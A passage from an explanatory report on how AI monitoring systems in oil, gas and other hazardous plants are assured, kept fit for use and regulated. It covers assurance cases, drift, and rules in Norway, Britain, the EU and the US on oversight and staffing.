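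Other hazards have no such sensor. An operator may be the only one who can recognise a growing spray of liquid on a camera screen and press the shutdown button. If the operator misses one in ten such leaks and an independent AI trigger misses one in five, together they would miss one in 50. Since the trigger only adds a way to start the shutdown, even a mediocre model could prevent accidents. If the company doesn't count the trigger towards its required risk reduction, the trigger might also qualify for level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to meeting the acceptable level of risk.

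The main objection to letting an AI monitor shut down a plant automatically is false alarms. At the strictest setting in the earlier camera example, the monitor raised 0.4 false alarms a day, which would mean nearly 150 needless shutdowns a year if each one stopped the plant. Shutdowns are expensive, and restarting a plant has its own dangers, as Texas City showed. Requiring a conventional detector to confirm each alarm would prevent most of the false shutdowns, but the AI could then no longer trigger a shutdown for a leak that the conventional detector misses, and catching those leaks was the reason for adding it. An automatic AI trigger therefore makes most sense for actions that do little harm when they are unnecessary, such as starting a water spray or stopping a transfer pump.

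The trigger must also be unable to delay or cancel a conventional trip, and the operator must keep a shutdown button that works without the trigger. Even then, the benefit depends on the operator continuing to watch. If the operator relies on the AI and begins to miss half of the leaks instead of one in ten, the two together will miss one in ten, as many as the operator used to miss alone.

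## How is an AI monitoring system shown to be fit for use, and kept so?

Most AI monitors only warn or advise people, so the rules for safety integrity levels (SILs) do not cover them. In 2024, Markussen and colleagues knew of few established standards for advisory systems and none written specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry. Suppliers of products without a SIL can largely choose their own processors, operating systems and development methods, and decide how much checking to do beyond testing.

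The company running the plant therefore has to decide what evidence it wants before it relies on a monitor. The usual way to organise that evidence is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it.

### DNV's recommended practices

DNV's recommended practices are voluntary guides. One of them, DNV-RP-A203, sets out a process for qualifying any new technology, and Havtil's guidelines name it as a way to meet the Norwegian rules. But Markussen and colleagues, who work for DNV, admit that A203 is not enough for AI. It mainly covers physical components and has limited guidance on software.

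It also concentrates on whether the new technology works, but AI can change what the rest of the plant needs. For example, a plant may rely on an operator to notice something wrong on the screens and start a shutdown by hand. If a new AI system makes such problems harder to notice, the plant may need an automatic shutdown with extra sensors and more complex logic, a need that no test of the AI alone would reveal.

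DNV-RP-0671 covers the whole system that contains the AI, including its users and surroundings. DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes a process with four steps:

1. Describe the system, find out what matters to the people it affects, and turn this into claims.
2. Plan how to support each claim, with the most work where uncertainty and possible harm are greatest.
3. Collect evidence through tests, simulation and monitoring.
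4. Judge whether the evidence justifies confidence, and change the system if it does not.

The company repeats these steps throughout the system's life, whenever the system or its surroundings change.

Different firms often make the camera, write the software and run the control room. Under RP-0671, each can assure its own part as a separate module. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a DNV presentation on the safe use of AI, describes "assurance contracts" that keep the modules consistent. For example, a software supplier may claim a detection rate that holds only if the lens is clean. A contract could then make the plant responsible for showing that the lens stays clean. Without that contract, each firm may assume that another is checking the lens.

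Other practices deal with the parts of an AI system. DNV-RP-0510 is for data-driven applications, such as a model that learns a pump's normal vibration from past readings. DNV (2023) announced nine new or updated practices for data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins (computer models of real equipment).

### York's method for the model

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method from the University of York that covers only the machine-learning component. Developers first establish what the model must do within the wider system. They turn this into measurable requirements, such as a maximum share of missed leaks, and then specify and collect the data. After training the model, they test it on data not used in its development. Finally, they check it again in the installed system.

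*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a road-sign detector. The final test images deliberately include a high share of difficult but realistic cases, such as fog combined with low light, so the test is demanding but its result does not forecast performance in service. To measure the effect of fog, developers add increasing amounts of artificial fog to the images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare that level with the fog they expect on the road. A supplier of gas cameras could do the same, although artificial fog may not affect infrared images as real fog does.

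The check after installation matters because a camera's small processor may run a compressed version of the model. Developers have to repeat their tests on that version, which may perform worse than the original.

The requirements for the model also depend on how many of its errors people will catch, and Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to allow for automation bias when setting them. Suppose a plant will accept one missed leak in 100 and assumes that operators notice 80 per cent of the leaks the model misses. The model may then miss 5 per cent of all leaks. If operators notice only 20 per cent of those, a model that exactly meets this requirement leaves the plant missing four leaks in 100.

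AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train once on labelled examples, so it suits cameras better than newer agents based on language models. It also does not cover the rest of the system, which needs other guidance. York's guidance for whole systems, SACE, sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. A company could also use an AMLAS case as the software supplier's module under DNV-RP-0671.

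The method takes a lot of work. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied it to an emergency brake that uses a camera to detect pedestrians in a driving simulator. They kept the range of driving conditions to a minimum, but still produced a large safety case with 34 items of evidence. They also found that simulated images were particularly poor examples of scenes with nothing to detect. A gas camera's false-alarm rate measured in simulation would likewise be unreliable, because a simulator is unlikely to include all the steam, exhaust and insects of a real site.

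### An assurance case for a gas-leak camera

Suppose a gas terminal wants an infrared camera system to watch its compressors. The top claim might be that the system and the control-room operator will together find at least 70 per cent of leaks above an agreed size, and begin to isolate them within five minutes. Six narrower claims, with illustrative figures, could support it:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
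|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The camera can see well enough 90% of the time, despite fog, darkness, steam and flare light, and reports when it cannot | A year of site weather and visibility records; staged gas releases in each condition; tests of the "cannot see" warning |
| Training data | The images represent this site's gases, equipment and seasons | Records of where the images came from; a second person's check of the labels; a count of images for each condition |
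| Detection rate | When it can see, the system detects 90% of leaks | Staged releases of different sizes and in different places, using the installed camera |
| False alarms | The system raises no more than one a week | Several months of operation on site, including winter |
| Unfamiliar input | The system flags scenes unlike its training data | Tests with kinds of scene that developers kept out of the training data |
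| Operator's response | The operator begins to isolate the leak within five minutes of 90% of true alarms | Timed, unannounced drills on every shift |

The three figures of 90 per cent multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, so they only just support the top claim. A supplier's advertised 90 per cent detection is only one of the three factors. The multiplication also assumes that leaks are equally likely in all weathers and that the operator responds as well on a bad night as on a clear day.

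Tests that support a detection claim overall may not support it in each operating condition. If the system detects all of 29 staged releases, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it detects at least 90 per cent of leaks overall. But if the company spreads those releases across clear daylight, light fog, night, steam and flare light, each condition gets about six. Six detections out of six in light fog show, at the same confidence, only that the system misses fewer than 39 per cent of leaks there. Supporting the 90 per cent claim in each of the five conditions would take 145 releases without a miss, 29 in each.

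The company can instead leave a condition such as heavy fog out of the claim, as long as the system detects it and someone takes over. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose pedestrian detector is only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. At the terminal, the system would report that the camera's view was obscured, and a supervisor would send out a patrol. Steam is more difficult because it can hide one valve while the rest of the picture stays clear, so the system would have to assess visibility separately for each part of the image.

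The claim about unfamiliar input is the hardest to support. Developers can add a check that measures how much each image differs from the training data, as Borg and colleagues did for their brake. To test the check, they can keep all images of warm gas, for example, out of the training data and see whether it flags them. But flagging warm gas is weak evidence that the check would flag a hazard nobody has thought of, and there is no list of such hazards to sample fairly. An accurate assurance case would describe this claim as only partly supported. The company would then need to show that something other than the camera would reveal the leak.

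### When an AI error raises no alarm

An AI monitor that has missed a hazard usually looks the same as one with nothing to report, so the shutdown valve and the emergency crew may be ready without anyone knowing they are needed. Markussen and colleagues expect that detecting such failures will be the main challenge for the safe use of AI in many cases.

The plant therefore needs a way to detect the unsafe state without relying on the AI. Where a simple measurement such as pressure can reveal the danger, an automatic trip with its own sensor is the best solution, because it works whatever caused the pressure to rise. A small gas leak may barely change the pressure, so the terminal would need separate gas detectors, or field operators with portable ones. For some advisory systems, operators can compare the AI's result with one from a conventional calculation.

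Relying on people to notice these states is a weaker safeguard. People need enough time and a deep understanding of the process, which Markussen and colleagues consider more valuable in most cases than understanding the AI. Even experts may overlook a small deviation, which is dangerous in a plant that runs close to its limits. Their screens may also show readings from the same faulty sensor or software that supplies the AI's data. Markussen and colleagues therefore want the industry to look for ways to detect these states automatically.

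A manual override that shares the AI's hardware is not independent of it, and the loss of protection can be large. Suppose an AI controller puts the process into a dangerous state once in ten years, and an operator with a separate stop button fails to prevent an accident one time in ten. The expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year. Now suppose the button is an icon on the AI's own computer, and 30 per cent of the dangerous states come from an overheated processor or a frozen operating system, which disables the icon too:

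0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.037 accidents a year

That is nearly four times as many. A hard-wired button would remove the shared fault, but the operator would still have to know when to press it, and could not tell that from a frozen display.

Risk calculations can easily hide such connections. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, uses the example of a driverless factory vehicle. HSE funded the work, but it does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. Four safeguards are meant to prevent a navigation error from causing a collision: an anomaly detector in the vehicle, a remote operator, a separate laser-based system and a hard-wired emergency stop. Chambers assumes one error in ten years and multiplies this by the failure probabilities of all four, which gives one collision in a million years.

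Yet Chambers notes that the anomaly detector may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data. If an analyst gives the detector no credit, and counts the remote operator and the emergency stop as one safeguard because the same person has to notice the problem, the estimate becomes one collision in 10,000 years. That is 100 times more frequent than before and misses the example's target of one in 100,000 years. Chambers concludes that nobody can assume the layers of protection in such a system are independent, which is a good reason not to multiply all four.

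### Running the new system beside the old one

Before relying on the camera, the terminal can run it in shadow mode, where it watches the real site while the existing system stays in charge. Hawkins and colleagues include this among the ways to test an installed model. It works very well for measuring false alarms, because every alarm comes from the real steam, weather and traffic on site.

The trial is much less informative about missed leaks. With one real leak a month, a three-month trial includes only three. Even if the camera found them all, its true miss rate could be as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The company would also learn of a miss only if someone found the leak another way. It therefore needs staged releases as well. If the camera's alarms go to an engineer instead of the control room during the trial, the trial provides no evidence about the operator's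 response.

### Drift, retraining and withdrawal

A model can lose accuracy even when its software hasn't changed, a problem engineers call drift. Markussen and colleagues list causes such as altered equipment, new operating procedures and data unlike anything in the training set. Paterson and colleagues recommend both online monitoring, which checks the model's performance as it runs, and offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that could make the original safety requirements wrong.

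Deploying an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard nobody had identified during design. Similarly, a gas camera could detect a leak but outline only part of the cloud, and a crew might walk into the rest.

One way to look for drift is to compare new images with the training images. Developers choose a property such as contrast, divide it into bands and record the share of images in each band. If pᵢ is a band's share in the training data and qᵢ is its share now, a common measure is:

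drift = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose 10 per cent of the training images had low contrast, 60 per cent medium and 30 per cent high, and the shares are now 30, 55 and 15 per cent. The drift score is 0.33; it would be zero if nothing had changed. A lens that is slowly getting dirty could cause this. The check needs no real leaks, so it can run every day, but it does not measure whether the model still finds gas. The change in the images may be harmless, or the model may be missing a new kind of leak in images with normal contrast.

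Only tests with known leaks can show whether the camera's detection rate has fallen, and they can take months to do so. If the rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the camera still has a 34 per cent chance of passing all of the next three monthly tests.

Retraining may restore the accuracy, but it produces a different model, so some of the old evidence no longer applies. Markussen and colleagues mention continuous adjustment as one remedy for drift, but that seems unwise for a gas camera, which could learn to treat a slowly growing leak as normal.

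Treating each retraining as a controlled change is safer. The company records the reason and the new data, repeats the tests, runs the new version in shadow and keeps the old version in case it needs to revert. DNV recommends identifying which claims a change affects, so that the company can reuse the evidence for the others. For example, after retraining a model, the company needs to run new detection tests but does not have to survey the camera's field of view again.

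A new version of a monitoring system can find more leaks overall but miss some that the old version found. If the old version finds 90 of 100 recorded leaks and the new one finds 92, the new version may have gained seven and lost five, and all five might be leaks at night. Software engineers normally check for such losses with regression testing, in which they repeat old tests and confirm that the results are the same. Markussen and colleagues warn that this is difficult with AI systems that can give different answers to the same input. Testers then have to run each case several times and compare success rates. They should also keep the test recordings away from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to those recordings.

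The company should decide in advance when it will withdraw the monitor, because after a failure there will be pressure to keep an expensive and convenient system. Grounds for withdrawal could include a high drift score, too many false alarms, a change in the gas that the terminal handles, or a camera missing at least two of three staged releases. A camera that still detects 90 per cent of leaks would fail this three-release test about 3 per cent of the time, and one that detects only 50 per cent would fail it half the time. The test would therefore rarely remove a camera that works well, but the company might have to repeat it several times before a failing camera is withdrawn.

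Withdrawing the system also requires a fallback. Paterson and colleagues suggest switching to another component or another way of operating. At the terminal, the fallback would be gas detectors and patrols, which might be inadequate if the company had cut patrols to pay for the camera.

### Continuous assurance and its critics

DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper that the company announced in March, makes this kind of continuing work a general principle. DNV (2026) describes four foundations for trustworthy AI:

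- a model of the entire system, including how the AI interacts with people and equipment
- a risk analysis that divides the system into manageable modules
- arguments that link each claim to evidence and assumptions
- assurance that continues as the AI and its surroundings change

DNV argues that existing assurance methods are a sound starting point, but that a single approval before use is not enough. The argument is persuasive, though the announcement contains principles but no measurements of whether continuous assurance prevents accidents.

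DNV has sometimes exaggerated how fast AI changes. In 2023, it wrote that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that would normally last three to five years. This might be true of a model that learns continuously, but a fixed model does not change when it processes another image. The plant it monitors may still change.

DNV also has a commercial interest, because it writes the guidance and sells assurance. DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* predicts that tools of this kind will almost certainly create opportunities for assurance services. Investors and entrepreneurs attended the launch of the 2026 paper in San Francisco, according to DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance*. This commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and DNV's staff openly described the limits of A203. But DNV's support for continuous assurance is not independent evidence that it works. York's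 support is not fully independent of DNV's, since DNV reports joint research with the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

Critics have more basic doubts about assurance cases. The people who write them start from the conclusion that the system is safe, so they have more reason to look for supporting evidence than for contrary evidence. It is also unclear how much evidence is enough. Borg and colleagues cite earlier researchers on AI in cars who considered it an open question how to decide whether a safety case covers a concern sufficiently. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*, a preprint from July 2026, reports a workshop at which experienced practitioners identified critical gaps in assurance, including in how people and autonomous systems work together.

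An explicit argument is still easier to challenge than a single test score. Readers of the terminal's six claims can see that the one about unfamiliar input has weak support, which a headline figure of 90 per cent detection would hide. This works only if someone with no stake in the answer reads the case critically. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes CABCA, a specification for assessing AI systems continuously. Suppliers can use it to assess themselves, or outside auditors can be given access to the evidence. Outside auditors are clearly preferable for a monitor that people's lives may depend on.

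DNV acknowledges that companies often produce assurance cases late and update them only sporadically, so that the case no longer matches the system. It proposes connecting the assurance case to the software that developers use to train, release and monitor models, an approach it calls AssuranceOps. A new version or a drift warning would then prompt a review of the claims it affects. This should help to keep the technical evidence current. But the evidence about operators could still go out of date, because someone has to organise each drill, whereas a computer can produce a new drift score every day.

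## What do regulators and laws demand of the company that runs the plant?

Legislators wrote most safety laws for oil, gas and energy plants without AI in mind. These laws set goals, such as preventing major accidents, and hold the company that runs the plant responsible for meeting them. The company can ask the supplier of an AI monitor for evidence, but it can't transfer that responsibility to the supplier. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI directly, though many monitors at refineries and on platforms may fall outside its strictest category.

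The rules matter most when a company wants to cut patrols or control-room staff because an AI monitor is now watching.

### Norway applies its existing rules

On 21 May 2025, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) sent a letter to oil companies, rig owners and onshore plants. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) goes through 15 sets of existing requirements and gives examples of how each applies to AI. It adds no new ones, because the regulations prescribe results and leave the choice of technology to the company. These are the most relevant to an AI monitor:

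| Subject | What the company must ensure |
|---|---|
| Barriers | AI in a barrier meets the same requirements for reliability, robustness and independence as any other part |
| Testing | Tests reflect the real conditions of use and cover faults and accidents as well as normal running |
| Display | Users can easily see the limits and uncertainty of the AI's results |
| Maintenance | Staff maintain the model and its data throughout its life, and find and correct biases |
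| Training | People who use the AI take part in training and drills |
| Staffing | Enough competent people are available to monitor and control the system at all times |
| Participation | Users and employee representatives have a say in development and introduction |

In the earlier gas terminal example, camera results from clear days would not meet the testing requirement, and a screen that showed "no leak" while fog hid the compressor would not meet the display requirement.

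Fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems must work independently of other systems, and Havtil says this still applies if a company builds AI into them. Using one model for both the gas detectors and the shutdown logic would undermine that separation.

If a company doesn't know enough about how a solution affects safety, the rules also require it to choose one that reduces the uncertainty. Havtil considers the basis for decisions about AI in safety-related systems to be limited, and that the precautionary principle should therefore apply. A company therefore can't defend a monitor on the grounds that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

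The staffing requirement doesn't specify how many people are needed. But tests have to cover accidents, and displays have to work in critical situations, so a company that based its staffing only on quiet shifts would have a weak case. If it wants one operator to supervise two AI-monitored units, it should be able to show that one is enough when both units have problems at the same time.

### What Norwegian inspectors have found

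Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, found many companies far from meeting these expectations. They draw on the regulator's audits and meetings with the industry since 2018. Many managers and experts told them that an AI system would be safe because a human would always be there to step in, but often did not know the research on how badly humans do this. Companies also tended to assess one digital system and one user at a time, although a control room contains several people and many systems that affect each other.

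Lootz and colleagues describe suppliers who changed or updated a product without always telling the buyer, and contracts that left it unclear who would maintain the model. Companies sometimes brought users in late, or asked them only about normal operations. They frequently left safety delegates, the workers' elected safety representatives, out of digital projects. A chief executive on the Norwegian continental shelf said in an interview that the biggest risk with AI was failing to use it, and favoured using AI to monitor safety barriers.

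Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew the hazards well and wanted to qualify their systems properly. They do not count how many companies fell into each group, so although their account is good evidence that these weaknesses exist, it gives little indication of how common they are. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz adds that no company has reported an AI incident to the regulator, and that nobody has drawn up criteria for reporting one. Without such criteria, the lack of reports is not evidence that the systems are safe.

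Havtil has begun to enforce the rule on qualifying new technology, mainly in drilling. In 2022, it ordered the energy company Equinor to set criteria for testing Novos, an automated drilling system. By September 2025, Equinor was using Novos on several facilities but still rated it only "ready for first use". Havtil (2025) called it a serious breach to use Novos on additional facilities before completing its qualification, and ordered Equinor to complete the qualification before any further facility used the system. In February, Havtil (2026) also ordered another company, Vår Energi, to show that its automated drilling systems meet the safety requirements before using them.

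Regulators have also issued orders about control rooms. At Equinor's Johan Sverdrup field, operators became responsible for an additional processing platform. Havtil (2026) found that new alarms arrived too fast, in both normal and critical situations, for operators to perceive and process them in time. Equinor had not corrected a similar fault that the regulator recorded in 2023. It had eight weeks to introduce temporary measures and has until 31 August 2027 to reduce the alarm rate. An AI monitor added to that control room would send more alarms to operators who already receive too many.

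The most relevant case for staffing is Yggdrasil, a development where Aker BP plans to run manned and unmanned platforms from a control room on land. In May, the regulator Havtil (2026) found four breaches there, including in how Aker BP qualified automated sequences and involved employees in digital projects. In November, the trade magazine Offshore (2026) reported that the regulator had raised concerns about risk management in the use of AI at Yggdrasil.

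Norway does allow companies to remove people from a platform. In 2017, the regulator audited a plan to leave the Valemon platform periodically unmanned and run it from land. It found four points to improve but no breach, according to Offshore Energy's *Safety body looks into Statoil's Valemon control room solution*. When inspectors returned in March this year, they found five breaches, including inadequate monitoring of the alarm systems and a failure to update the control-room displays (Havtil, 2026). The audit summary does not attribute these faults to the move to land, but they show that a company with a sound plan for running a site with fewer people must also maintain the systems that replace them.

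The orders and audit summaries are about automation and alarms and mostly do not mention AI, although Lootz and colleagues count automated drilling among the industry's AI applications. The same rules apply to an AI monitor, so these documents are still the best guide to how the regulator would treat one.

### Britain's duty to reduce risk

British law also sets goals. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies whatever technology a company uses, and HSE confirmed in a 2026 statement that the Act covers AI. A company must assess the risk from any AI that affects health and safety at work, including the risk of a cyberattack. It must then reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable".

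In British law, this phrase means that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If cost and benefit are roughly equal, the company must still adopt the measure. Inspectors usually ask first whether a site follows established good practice, and weigh cost against risk where there is none. AI monitors are close to the second case, since HSE describes benchmarks for AI as still developing.

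Companies that hold large quantities of dangerous substances on site have further duties under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015. They must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and those with larger sites must show how they do this in a safety report. A company that relied on an AI monitor for leak detection would need to cover the monitor in its safety report and safety management system, including what happens when it fails.

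A simplified calculation shows how the duty might apply to patrols. Suppose a site has an AI monitor and wants to drop one daily patrol that costs £50,000 a year. The company estimates that the patrol cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would kill two people from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. If it values each death prevented at £2 million, the patrol is worth:

(0.002 − 0.001) × 2 × £2,000,000 = £4,000 a year

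The cost is 12.5 times the benefit. If the company regards anything above ten times as grossly disproportionate, it can argue that the patrol is not reasonably practicable.

Suppose that control-room operators have come to rely on the monitor and overlook more of what it misses, so that the chance of the accident without the patrol is really 1 in 200. The patrol would then be worth £16,000 a year. Because it costs only about three times that, the company must keep it. The result depends on how well people watch alongside the AI. HSE has also generally been reluctant to accept such calculations as grounds for removing an existing safeguard.

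Section 6 of the 1974 Act covers AI and machine-learning software for use at work, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. Suppliers therefore also have a duty to do whatever testing is necessary to ensure the software is safe, but the law prescribes no particular tests.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024) states that Britain has no regulatory framework for the safe use of AI in process control. HSE says the general law already applies. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a company can know it has a duty without knowing what evidence would satisfy an inspector. HSE plans to publish guidance on how the law applies to AI as part of its 2026/27 work.

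HSE has also examined AI in major-hazard plants in a study, "Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications", supported by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is probably the SAFEHAZ project listed in the Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. HSE's science centre and the consultancy Emlyn Square received a grant for that project from a scheme offering up to £200,000. HSE lists the study among its completed work but gives no results, so the study offers companies no practical help yet.

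### When is an AI monitor high-risk in the European Union?

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" AI systems. One high-risk category, critical infrastructure, includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The Act's introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls as examples, so a system can qualify even if it only raises an alarm.

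Lootz and colleagues expect AI in the offshore and energy sectors to count as high-risk, because the Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes energy production, transport and distribution. This seems too broad, because the high-risk category is narrower than that definition. The definition comes from another EU law, which lists oil production and refining among its sectors, but the high-risk category does not mention oil. On a plain reading, a fire monitor at a refinery that makes petrol and diesel falls outside the category.

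An offshore gas platform is harder to classify because, although its gas may end up in homes, the Act does not make clear whether "supply" begins at the well or only once the gas enters the public network. There is a much stronger case that a terminal feeding the network is part of the supply.

A monitor can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that certain EU product laws require an independent body to assess. These laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other things. A model that shuts off the feed to a pressure vessel before the vessel exceeds its limits could qualify. A gas camera's explosion-proof housing probably doesn't make its leak-detection software high-risk, because the housing certificate is about whether the camera could ignite gas.

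Companies may overlook a third category, employment. *The EU AI Act*, a guide from the Norwegian law firm BAHR, includes task allocation and performance monitoring in this category. A camera that records which workers fail to wear helmets and reports them to their managers could therefore be high-risk, even if the same refinery's fire monitor is not.

| AI monitor | Likely position under the Act |
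|---|---|
| Leak alarm at a terminal feeding the public gas network | High-risk, as critical infrastructure |
| Fire alarm at a power station supplying the public | High-risk, as critical infrastructure |
| Fire alarm at an oil refinery | Not high-risk through the infrastructure category |
| Gas alarm on an offshore gas platform | Unclear |
| Automatic trip for a pressure vessel | High-risk if the product needs independent assessment |
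| Camera that assesses individual workers' behaviour | Probably high-risk, as employment |

Even a high-risk monitor does not yet have to meet these duties. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to BAHR, it postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety systems in products. It did not change which activities count as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A monitor that a plant installs now may therefore be exempt for years.

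Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market. Teige (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the government is still preparing its own AI law and opened a consultation on the EU's changes on 30 October. The EU's AI rules may not apply to Norwegian platforms, because the government has long held that the agreement linking Norway to the single market doesn't extend to the continental shelf.

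### Human oversight and self-learning machines

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on the output too much, which the article calls automation bias.

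That is an unusually direct legal recognition of the problem, but making operators aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. In the Berlin experiment, a warning alone did little to stop students from overlooking the aid's first miss. A supplier could put a notice about automation bias on the screen and claim to have dealt with it. The broader requirement that oversight be effective gives a regulator grounds to ask for more, such as results from tests with operators.

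The company using a high-risk system has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it at work. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of overseers or limit how many systems one person may supervise.

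From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation adds rules for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent body, rather than the manufacturer, must assess these components before sale. Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. An AI system that stops a crane when someone walks underneath might be covered. A camera that watches a whole process unit for leaks is less likely to be, because it is not part of a machine.

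The phrase "self-evolving" clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but a supplier may argue that it does not cover a model trained once and then left unchanged. The regulation also excludes mobile offshore units, such as drilling rigs, and the machinery installed on them.

A refinery whose monitors fall outside all these categories must still comply with the EU's Seveso III Directive on major accidents, which Britain's COMAH rules implement. Its safety management system must cover alarm management, training and planned changes to the plant. Seveso III does not apply to offshore production, which a separate EU directive covers.

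### American rules on alarms, workload and change

The main US federal rules for process plants and pipeline control rooms are more specific than the British and Norwegian rules about what a company must check. They do not mention AI, but some of the checks suit AI monitors well.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety management standard covers plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. A company must analyse the hazards of each process, including human factors and what happens if controls fail, and repeat the analysis at least every five years. It must also inspect and test its sensors, alarms and interlocks. Before it changes the technology, equipment or procedures, it must review the effect on safety and train the people affected. Installing an AI monitor would normally require such a review.

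The standard does not explicitly require a review when a company only cuts staff. After the Texas City explosion, CSB recommended that OSHA amend the standard to require a review of changes in staffing levels, experience and budgets. OSHA has not done so, but it advised in 2009 that organisational changes need a review if they affect equipment, technology or procedures. Replacing a patrol with a camera would probably need a review, because the operating procedures would change.

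Since 2017, California has required refineries to have a team assess the effect on process safety before they reduce staffing levels or substantially increase employees' responsibilities for more than 90 days. Federal rules also require offshore operators to review personnel changes.

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) enforces separate rules for pipeline controllers. At least once a month, a company must identify safety-related alarms that staff have inhibited or that have sounded falsely. At least once a year, it must check the alarm settings and measure each controller's workload to make sure controllers have enough time to analyse and respond to alarms. It must also limit their working hours and give them enough time off duty for eight hours of continuous sleep.

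These checks would reveal several of the problems in earlier examples. The monthly review would show a camera monitor with 43 false alarms a day if its alarms reached the control system, and it would also show an alarm that staff had muted. The workload review should also show the time controllers spend checking the false alarms. But neither review would reveal a leak that the monitor missed, or whether the controller had stopped looking for leaks.

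PHMSA also requires a company to inspect the route of a hazardous liquid pipeline at least 26 times a year, with no more than three weeks between inspections. The company can do this on foot, by vehicle, from the air or by other suitable means. An AI system could analyse pictures taken from an aircraft, but a leak detection system in the control room does not replace the inspections, however accurate it is.

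### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators control staffing more tightly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for conventional reactors set minimum numbers of licensed operators and require one at the controls whenever a reactor is running. A company that wants fewer operators needs the commission's approval. In 2021, the commission accepted a plan by the designer NuScale for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, after NuScale had tested crews in a simulator under demanding conditions. The case did not depend on AI, but it is a useful precedent because the company had to show that the smaller crew could cope before relying on it.

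A standard licence condition requires British nuclear sites to keep adequate staff, but Britain has no equivalent national table of staff numbers. The condition also requires sites to assess any change in organisation or resources that might affect safety. The most significant changes can require the agreement of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

ONR has also explored AI with HSE and the Environment Agency in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and developers work through a proposed use before anyone relies on it. ONR has published a report on characterising AI that includes a design in which separate checking systems limit what the AI can do. These checking systems resemble the independent shutdown systems that process plants already use.

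### May a company cut patrols or control-room staff?

None of these regimes has a general ban on reducing staff after a company installs an AI monitor, but under all of them the company needs more justification than the installation itself. The regimes differ in what the company must show and who must agree.

| Regime | Fixed minimum | What the company must show before a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian petroleum | None in Havtil's letter | The AI is qualified, enough competent people remain to monitor it in an emergency, and employees have had a say |
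| British major-hazard sites | None | Risk is still as low as reasonably practicable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | Competent people with enough support oversee the AI |
| US process plants | None | A safety review, if technology, equipment or procedures change |
| California refineries | None | A team has assessed the staffing cut itself |
| US pipelines | 26 route inspections a year for hazardous liquids | Controllers still have time to respond to alarms |
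| US conventional reactors | Licensed operators, by number | The regulator has approved an exemption or another staffing plan |

The company usually makes the first judgement. A refinery in Norway or Britain can often change a patrol schedule without asking the regulator, which may examine the decision only at the next inspection or after an accident, so a responsible company can't treat the regulator's silence as approval. Havtil issued its orders on Novos more than three years apart, and Equinor installed the system at other facilities in between.

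Patrols are especially easy to undervalue because informal checks do not count in the risk calculation, as at the site with the solvent tanks. A company following any of these rules in good faith would have to find out what its patrols contribute. It could record every fault that field operators find over several months and check how many the AI monitor also found. If the patrols found corroded supports, stuck gauges and noisy pumps while the monitor found only gas, the monitor could not replace them.

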